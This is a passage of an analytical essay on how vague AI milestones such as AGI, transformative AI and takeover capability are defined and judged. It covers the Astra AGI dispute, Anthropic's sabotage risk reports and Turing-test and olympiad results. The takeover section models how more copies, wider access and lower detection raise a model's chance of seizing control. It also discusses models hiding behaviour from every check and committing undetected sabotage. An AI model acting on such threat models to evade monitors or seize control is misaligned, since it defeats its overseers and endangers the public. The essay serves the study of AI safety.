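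Chollet's definition requires this kind of efficiency, but there are others. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Another measure is how much a system had to read before it started. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. So Astra is more efficient than people in the number of moves it makes, but far less efficient in energy and reading. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

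Other objections also depend on the definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI had to match every human ability, but they are nearly irrelevant under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

### Is "AGI" true of Astra on every definition, on some or on none?

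Supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. On this view, we can sort out such a dispute by applying each serious definition of AGI to Astra and seeing whether the verdicts agree.

Some people define AGI loosely enough that Astra easily qualifies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he and Peter Norvig had argued the same in 2023. On this view, generality is separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were clumsy, but they were general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics,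 argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They pointed out that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect or able to do everything.

Forrester also says yes, using criteria it published in August 2025. The first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, requires a system to build tools, learn and collaborate. Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3 and learned within a session, though it retained nothing afterwards. But a system at this first stage only has to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a narrow standard for general intelligence.

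| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Language models have met this for years |
| Forrester, first stage | Yes, narrowly | Builds tools, and learns within a session |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Undecided | No agreed set of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown, probably no | Weak results on whole jobs |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | One benchmark cannot establish "any skill" |
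| Hendrycks and colleagues | Very probably no | Does not retain what it learns |
| Marcus and Brundage | No, according to Marcus | Too few of the ten tasks |

For the charter, OpenAI reported at launch that Astra completed 41 per cent of the tasks on AutomationBench and 73 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credits Astra with one or two of the ten tasks. One of the ten is turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI reported using Astra to do this with a solution that a stronger internal model had proposed to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society warns that Astra gets no credit for what a different OpenAI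 model did, and this applies to all seven rows.

If every definition on the list counts, "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false. Astra is a borderline case, and Brockman and Marcus can both be competent speakers who know the facts. But this result depends on which definitions are admissible, and that is itself vague. If we exclude definitions that early chatbots already met and those that work in one domain can satisfy, both clear yeses disappear, leaving a mixture of "no" and "not shown". A definition's age doesn't settle whether it belongs on the list either, since Musser notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago.

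In a similar exercise, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, one supported the claim, three did not, and the economic family was undecided for lack of evidence about jobs. The family that supported the claim counts performance on tasks, and the person making the claim can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones had to reconstruct that definition from popular usage and did all the scoring alone. Aguilera Briones also tested only whether a definition could certify the claim, which is a weaker test than whether the claim is true, because a system may meet a definition before anyone has run the tests to show it.

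Disagreement over whether Astra is AGI shows only that it is not a clear case. Huxiu draws a stronger conclusion, that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because a system that had really crossed the line would end the argument. It is true that few people would object to calling a system AGI if it outperformed people at everything, learned as they do and remembered what it learned, since it would satisfy every row of the table. But treating an unclear case as a "no" means adopting the most demanding definition on the list without arguing for it.

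### The clause that put a price on the word

For several years, a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, when Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI insisted on a term under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The term was meant to keep such an important invention from becoming one company's property. The contract did not define AGI, which was dangerous for both companies because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

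A further investment in 2023 added a second trigger, the reported profit figure of about $100 billion. The figure is precise, but it is a poor measure of capability because profit also depends on prices and competition. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits could collapse even though its system was as capable as before. The figure also applied to what a system could earn, so one side would have had to forecast the profits and persuade the other to accept the forecast.

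In October 2025, when Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the restructured OpenAI, the two companies added a requirement that an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's verdict on a system like Astra would have depended heavily on who sat on it, and a panel of Agüera y Arcas, Chollet and Marcus would probably have split.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. In April, before anyone had tested them, the companies replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with fixed dates, including 2032 for the end of Microsoft's licence. Everyone can agree on whether a date has passed, and no definition of AGI has produced that level of agreement, but a date doesn't measure what an AI system can do.

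The change may help explain why people used the word so freely five months later. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer connected to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Under the old contract, the same remark by OpenAI's president could have started a legal dispute.

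### A target that blurs on arrival

Toner concludes that the term "AGI" has become almost useless. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and places today's systems inside it, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Three people can believe they agree about AGI when one means a current model with access to tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and was plainly general in a way earlier systems were not.

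On a more charitable reading of this history, AGI was a useful goal even though its boundary was unclear. A goal can be clear enough to guide research from a distance and still become vague as researchers get close. A road sign to London is useful 200 miles away, although people disagree about where London begins, and the driver needs something more exact only on reaching the suburbs. Researchers who set out to build AGI in 2002 knew that spam filters didn't qualify, so the term gave their work a direction.

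Toner accepts much of this and says that AGI "had a good run". The two readings differ mainly over whether the term's vagueness is a failure of the concept or is to be expected of any large, distant goal. If vagueness is to be expected, a laboratory can keep using the term to describe its ambitions. Neither reading supports using it today to trigger a payment or a safeguard, because a trigger matters only when the goal is reached, which is when the term is least clear.

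Toner suggests naming the specific change one has in mind instead. The options include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that is conscious, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Some of these would be much easier to check than others. "As adaptable as humans" raises the same questions about which humans and which tasks, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Whether an AI system could keep its own power stations and chip factories running is closer to an ordinary factual question, though removing the people to test it would be unsafe.

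Toner is content to use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. The term is just as fuzzy as "AGI", but superintelligence is still distant enough for the word to indicate a general direction. By the same reasoning, the word will stop being useful as systems approach superintelligence, and one reader replied to Toner that this had already begun.

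## Transformative AI and the capability to take over

Defining AGI requires choosing which abilities count, but two other thresholds avoid that choice. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the great economic revolutions did, whatever abilities it has. Takeover capability is the ability to seize control from humanity. No benchmark can directly test for either, because both depend on how the rest of the world responds.

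### Defining AI by its effects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the funder Open Philanthropy as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such an AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. A system that could only read scientific papers and design experiments would qualify if its discoveries changed the world that much.

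Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across this definition misunderstood it. One possible reason is that the comparison sets a higher bar than it seems to. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, yet in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) place it a level below the Industrial Revolution, which began self-sustaining economic growth that has lasted ever since.

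Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do all the work needed from human scientists to develop a technology that later becomes "widely credited" with driving such a transition. The second is to be able to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. The third is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Karnofsky called this version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do over half the world's paid work but laws stopped employers from using it, it would meet the detailed definition without causing any transition. Only the second condition can be checked in advance, since the others depend on what historians eventually conclude.

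Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels instead.

| Level | Change that the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
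| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. This definition is useful, but irreversibility alone does not make a change important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is now almost impossible to replace. The levels therefore also depend on how broad and how extreme a change is, and neither has a cut-off.

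All three levels concern AI with the "potential" for such change, because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. This makes the definition usable before the effects appear, but also much easier to meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the surveillance technology of their time could irreversibly change policing and state power if governments used it widely, which depended more on politics than on further technical progress. On that view, AI had already reached the lowest level.

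It may also be impossible to say which system caused a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology, even the steam engine, had caused a radical transformation on its own. If AI causes a similar transformation, the change may come from many models and the businesses built around them. In that case, a developer could not tell whether its latest model was the transformative one.

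### A cut-off in economic growth

Some forecasters use a growth rate instead of a historical comparison. In a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra noted that growth in world output rose from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. Cotra counted AI as transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would cause another tenfold increase in economic growth, to 20 to 30 per cent a year. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used 30 per cent a year in 2021 to define "explosive growth". An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three.

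Suppose we adopt the rule that transformative AI has arrived if world output grows by at least 20 per cent in a calendar year. Statisticians publish a first estimate for 2035 the following spring and revise it as better data come in. The figures below are invented, with the first estimate of 2034 output set at 100.

| Date of estimate | Output in 2034 | Output in 2035 | Growth | At least 20 per cent? |
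|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036, first estimate | 100 | 119 | 19% | No |
| 2037, after fuller business surveys | 100 | 121 | 21% | Yes |
| 2039, after a revision to the earlier year | 102 | 121 | 18.6% | No |

The cut-off is precise, but the verdict changes twice in three years. Real growth also depends on the estimate of inflation. If spending rises by 30 per cent and prices by 8 per cent, real growth is 20.4 per cent. If prices rise by 9 per cent, it is 19.3 per cent, so a small disagreement about prices can decide whether growth meets the cut-off. Growth estimates can also be revised long afterwards. In 1985 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimate of British growth between 1801 and 1831 from about 3 per cent a year to about 2.

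Growth figures can also miss benefits. Suppose an AI service replaces a million medical consultations at $100 each with three million equally good ones at $1 each. Total spending falls from $100 million to $3 million. If statisticians treat the AI service as the same product at a lower price, they will record that output tripled. If they treat it as a new product, most of the benefit will not appear in the figures. Benefits may also appear late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that economists often expect a widely useful technology to raise productivity noticeably only after people have made many complementary inventions.

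Forecasters can tolerate these problems. Two people betting on the rule can agree to use the first estimate a named agency publishes, and waiting for it does them little harm. A broad forecast needs even less precision. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and moving the boundary by a year or two would hardly affect that claim.

Safeguards have to be in place before the harm they are meant to prevent, so a safety trigger can't depend on data that might arrive only after the harm. Under the rule above, safeguards would have started in 2037, two years after the growth, and lapsed in 2039. If the change is practically irreversible, safeguards that start afterwards are too late. Growth might also never reach the cut-off in the cases that matter most, since an AI system that seized power or started a war could shrink the economy.

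### What a system would do if it tried

Takeover capability is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a system could have the capability for years without attempting a takeover, so a record of good behaviour is little evidence that the system lacks it.

The simplest analysis of a disposition uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were the case. On this analysis, a system has takeover capability if it would succeed if it tried. According to the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, we should imagine the system trying while changing as little else about the world as possible. But it's unclear what to keep the same. A power-seeking model might have behaved suspiciously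 during training, and its developer might have restricted its access in response. The attempt might succeed if we hold the model's present access fixed and fail if we let the developer react.

It is also unclear whether a model's capability to take over depends on human defences. A glass wrapped in foam would survive a fall, but we still call it fragile, because the foam only masks the fragility. If defences are like foam, a well-guarded model can have takeover capability even though any attempt would fail. The threshold would then depend on what the model could do without defences in place, and a fairly weak system might succeed under those conditions.

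Other dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick gives the example of a key that has the power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Takeover capability is more like the key's power than the glass's fragility, because taking over means overcoming the opponents a system actually has.

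A simple calculation shows how much the surroundings can matter. Imagine that a takeover requires W days of work by one copy of a model, that N copies share the work equally, and that the attempt fails if anyone detects it before the work is finished. If the chance of detection is d each day, then

chance of success = (1 − d)^(W/N)

The table applies the formula to one model in five situations. The numbers are purely illustrative.

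| Copies | Work needed, in days for one copy | Daily chance of detection | Days to finish | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 5% | 30 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 3 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 3 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 9,000, because the model has less access | 5% | 9 | 63% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 20% | 30 | 0.1% |

With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the model has takeover capability in three of the five situations, and with a cut-off of 10 per cent, it has it in four. Real attempts would be less tidy, partly because a larger group of copies would probably be easier to notice. But the model's ability is the same in every row, so a test of the model alone could not determine whether it had takeover capability.

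A developer can therefore push a model across the threshold without retraining it, by running more copies or giving it more access. Defenders can bring it back below the threshold by improving security. An assessment made at release may be wrong a year later because the world has changed.

A complete test would require an actual attempt to take over. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network, but they can't simulate how governments, businesses and other AI systems would respond to a takeover. They can still show that a model lacks an ability that any takeover would require, which supports ruling out that it could take over. But if the model has every ability they thought to test, they have to judge whether those abilities would be enough.

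### Self-sufficiency, the point of no return and hidden sabotage

Nobody can test for takeover capability directly, so people have proposed substitute thresholds. One is self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep themselves running without people. Toner included it among the changes that are easier to discuss than AGI. Self-sufficiency matters because an AI system that depends on human workers for electricity and chips would endanger itself by getting rid of them.

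A definition of AI self-sufficiency needs a time limit. A data centre with solar panels and spare parts might run for several years, but to continue indefinitely it would need new chips, and therefore mines, chemical plants and factories. The definition must also specify whether the AI systems start with the existing factories or have to build their own, and how many copies must survive. Even when precisely defined, self-sufficiency is an imperfect proxy for takeover capability. Dictators rule the farmers they depend on for food, and an AI system could similarly control people whose work it needed. A self-sufficient system might also be too weak to take over.

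Another substitute is the point of no return. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should care less about economic growth than about the day when they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly, which might come before growth speeds up. This threshold is closely connected to the purpose of a safety policy, but it is very hard to observe, because it depends on what people are able to do as well as on AI progress, and no obvious sign marks it.

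People's ability to reduce AI risk would probably also decline gradually, so the sorites argument applies to "significantly" too. The point of no return also depends on whose ability we mean. A government could perhaps still shut down a data centre after researchers had lost all influence over it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of irreversibility refers to any motivated group, so it would put the point of no return later than a definition based on what people are likely to do.

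The third substitute, the ability to carry out undetected sabotage, is the easiest to test. Researchers can give a model a task and a secret harmful goal, then see whether it achieves the goal without human reviewers noticing. The definition still has to specify who must fail to notice, and for how long. A flaw may do no harm if an engineer finds it within a week, but after a year it may have affected several later models.

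Anthropic links this ability to the point of no return by explaining that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. "Generally" is needed because some irreversible sabotage would be obvious, such as an AI system publicly releasing a dangerous virus. Unnoticed sabotage could also be easy to reverse, for example if the system secretly inserted an error into a program that nobody uses.

### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

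In Anthropic's policy, the category closest to a takeover threshold is "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for independent, goal-directed action and for deception. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that raises the chance of a global catastrophe later on, and does so "irreversibly and substantially".

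This wording depends partly on how people use a model, since it includes reliance and access, and the policy calls its entries "capability or usage" thresholds. A model could therefore reach the threshold because a company gave it more responsibility. For now, Anthropic thinks the category mainly concerns systems that large AI companies use internally, because such systems could influence how developers train their successors and assess their safety. It may later apply to systems in government.

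The policy also clarifies that "if it tried" means "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". Evidence that a model is well behaved is therefore irrelevant to whether it has crossed the threshold. That evidence becomes relevant once the model has crossed it, because Anthropic then recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage.

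Several other words, such as "substantial", have borderline cases. Suppose sabotage would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 5 to 6 per cent. People could disagree about whether that increase is substantial, and nobody could measure it, because such a catastrophe has never happened and may be years away.

The word "plausible" adds a different kind of uncertainty because it sets the standard of evidence. If experts think there is a 3 per cent chance that a model could carry out the sabotage, some people will call this plausible and others far-fetched. The wording also combines two possibilities, since it must be plausible that the systems could make a catastrophe more likely. Read broadly, it could cover almost any capable model with access to important systems.

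A low standard of evidence makes sense for an early warning, especially since the duties it triggers start out light. Anthropic plans to use its published risk reports to describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet its recommendation to the industry, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the risk is "merely plausible", the recommended argument can be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the models can't do. The argument has to become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

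Outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will consider a risk threshold crossed. The company acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle this, and that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The threshold therefore falls short of the UK government's standard that observers with the same information would agree on whether it had been crossed.

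People also disagree about how binding a company's commitments on internal use should be, which is where this threshold matters most. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

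### From "very low" to "low"

Because the threshold is so easy to meet, disagreements about the size of the risk are more informative. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and found problems with the strength of its reasoning in several places.

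In its next full assessment, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating, which makes the risk a borderline case between the two labels. Two readers could agree on the odds and still choose different labels if one takes "very low" to mean less than 1 in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean less than 1 in 100.

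The argument behind the rating is also graded in words. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which the company has not noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, none of which goes further than "unlikely" and two of which go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of four checks has a 30 per cent chance of missing a problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is

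0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or about 0.8 per cent. But if they fail together, because a model that can hide its behaviour from one check can hide it from all of them, the chance is still 30 per cent. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models are better at hiding their behaviour than it believes among the limitations of its assessment.

METR published a review of this part of the August report on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer may have other reasons to accept a conclusion, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's survey on automated research. METR's agreement therefore supports the "low" rating more than it supports Anthropic's method.

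The review was also limited in scope. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and its feedback changed none of the reviewers' conclusions.

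Reviewers who work only from a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. This limitation is particularly serious for a threshold that depends on how models are used. The reviewers had only Anthropic's own account of how much access it gives its models and how heavily its staff rely on them. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ, following an Anthropic announcement that described greater access for independent evaluators.

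## Past milestones and the disputes over whether they were met

Nobody has yet had to decide whether an AI system crossed a takeover threshold, but people have often disputed whether one reached some other milestone. Contest organisers, forecasters and executives described in advance what a system would have to do, a system then did something close to it, and others objected that it didn't meet the description. These cases are evidence about which kinds of wording let people agree on whether a milestone was met.

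### Two Turing tests and three pass marks

Alan Turing proposed a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to avoid arguing about what "think" means. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

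In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London with five programs and 30 judges. In each five-minute session, a judge chatted with a program and a person at the same time. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) gave the pass mark as "more than 30%" and declared that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

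The AI researcher Murray Shanahan replied that Turing had never set a pass mark of 30 per cent. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he pointed out that the figure came from Turing's prediction about the year 2000, not from his description of the game. If 30 per cent were the mark, a chatbot called PARRY would already have passed in 1972, when it convinced 48 per cent of psychiatrists that it was a patient with schizophrenia. Shanahan also thought the organisers had bent the rules by allowing a character whose youth and nationality excused its poor answers. Goostman's creator had likewise said that the boy's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

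The result was also close. If Goostman had fooled nine of the 30 judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed under Reading's rule, though it would still have fulfilled Turing's prediction. With so few judges, the true rate at which it fooled people could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent. Reading had an independent adjudicator, a professor from another university, but confirming the count doesn't show that 30 per cent was the right pass mark.

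In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much larger experiment and published their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received only a short instruction to seem human, while others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang.

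Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. Interrogators who guessed at random would produce the same result, so the experiment included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators chose ELIZA over the human only 23 per cent of the time, so they could usually tell a weak program from a person.

The table applies three pass marks to the same 1,023 games. The first is Reading's, the second is the one Jones and Bergen used, and the third is a stricter one they also tested.

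| System | Chosen as the human | More than 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | Pass | Pass | Only with paid participants |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Pass | Only with paid participants | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Pass | Only with paid participants | Fail |
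| ELIZA | 23% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

GPT-4.5 with the persona passes every mark, which is why its result has held up better than Goostman's. But the persona, a few lines of instructions, doubled its score. Jones and Bergen call the question of whether the model or the prompt's writers deserve the credit "a distinction without a difference". That is reasonable for judging whether people can be fooled, but the distinction matters when comparing models, because the persona is part of the harness.

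Even this experiment wasn't quite the test Turing described, because Jones and Bergen did not run the game with a man and a woman. They used 50 per cent as the standard, while in Turing's wording the standard is how often the man succeeds. GPT-4.5 would still pass unless men misled interrogators more than 73 per cent of the time. Turing also didn't specify how expert the interrogators should be or whether they should have a reason to try hard, so a longer test with experts would be a different threshold.

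A larger problem is that the test, which Turing proposed in place of the question of whether machines can think, now partly rewards a model for hiding what it knows. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 per cent of games. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a participant was human, so the model's persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge. GPT-4.5 passed the standard five-minute version, but few people would treat that as evidence of human-level intelligence.

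### The forecast whose tests went out of date

Requiring several tests reduces the weight on any single one. On the forecasting website Metaculus, whoever poses a question writes the criteria for resolving it, and participants estimate when, or whether, they will be met. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would meet four conditions.

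In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of them as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Condition | Model that Mollick credits | Difficulty in applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Prize's silver award | GPT-4.5 | The contest no longer runs |
| Score 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-3 | Models had beaten the original version before the question opened |
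| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | The rules limit training on past SAT papers, which outsiders can't easily check |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None | Somebody has to run the test |

The Winograd challenge shows how a test can become obsolete. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a test of common sense. A model is given a sentence such as "The sofa won't go through the door because it is too wide" and has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing "wide" to "narrow" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough. The first system to do better than chance scored 57 per cent in 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had exceeded 90 per cent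 by 2019.

Nobody seriously disputed those scores, but they did not convince people that the systems had common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the challenge to the Turing test, because a system could exploit weaknesses in either without having the intelligence the designers had in mind. Anthony's question required a "robust" version of the challenge, which avoids some of these weaknesses, but "robust" is vague.

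Mollick's count also doesn't show that a fifth requirement was met. The question asks for a unified system rather than a collection of separate programs, so the system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Mollick credits a different model for each of the three conditions. A later model could presumably do everything the earlier ones did, but somebody would have to show this.

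The Turing condition is the hardest to apply. Metaculus staff studied transcripts from old Loebner contests and concluded that the silver standard implied well-informed judges who were trying to expose the machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were ordinary members of the public, so GPT-4.5's result may not count. A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts by December 2024 but had not yet been resolved.

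The main question was still open in October 2025, when forecasters' combined estimate was October 2027. Four months later, by Mollick's count, the Atari game was the only criterion still unmet. Yet by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had completed a much longer video game, *Pokémon FireRed*, in about 50 hours of play. The lack of a result on a 1984 platform game is probably weak evidence about what current systems can do. Developers gain little from running that test, and the criteria don't require anyone to run it. A threshold can therefore remain formally unmet long after systems have gained the abilities its author had in mind.

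### Olympiad gold and the missing marking scheme

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points. Its organisers mark the answers and set the score needed for each medal. The IMO gave forecasters a test they had not designed, with new problems every year.

In early 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, recorded forecasts of its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold by the 2025 contest and a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16 per cent. They agreed on how to identify the hardest problem, normally number 6, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results. Yudkowsky objected to one existing version of the challenge because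 it required developers to publish their AI before the contest, and a capable system could fail that condition for reasons unrelated to its ability.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Both models missed problem 6. Only one of three similar milestones was therefore met. An AI reached gold, but no AI solved the hardest problem, and no developer met the condition of publishing the system first.

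The dispute was over whether OpenAI could claim gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered. Olympiad coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students', and Google DeepMind (2025) published the organisers' confirmation of its score. OpenAI ran its own test under the students' time limits and announced the result two days before Google. Analytics India Magazine reports that three former medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's solutions and agreed unanimously on the scores.

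Some of the anger was about the timing of OpenAI's announcement, which doesn't affect whether its model reached the standard. Willison records that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to be recognised first. OpenAI's Noam Brown answered that his company had spoken to an Olympiad board member before posting.

The objection about marking does affect whether OpenAI's model met the gold threshold. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, said in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* that the organisers have their own grading guideline. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports the resulting criticism that OpenAI's answers had not been graded under it. Markers can disagree about whether to deduct a point for a small gap in a proof, and OpenAI's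 claimed score of 35 was the minimum for gold that year. If an official marker had taken one point off any of the five proofs, the model would have earned silver.

OpenAI never obtained an official mark for 2025, but Google's result soon settled any forecast that some AI would reach gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, records the forecast as correct, citing Google's result. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano did, which earned him what forecasters call one bit of credit. This is only slight evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since both had thought gold unlikely.

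AI systems met the harder milestone a year later. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that summer's Olympiad. Several systems scored a perfect 42, and Cotra's review on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) called the forecast "decisively achieved". Because these systems got full marks on every problem, the result doesn't depend on the cut-off for gold or on which problem is considered the hardest.

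### Ninety per cent of which code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He gave few details beyond the percentage and the timeframe.

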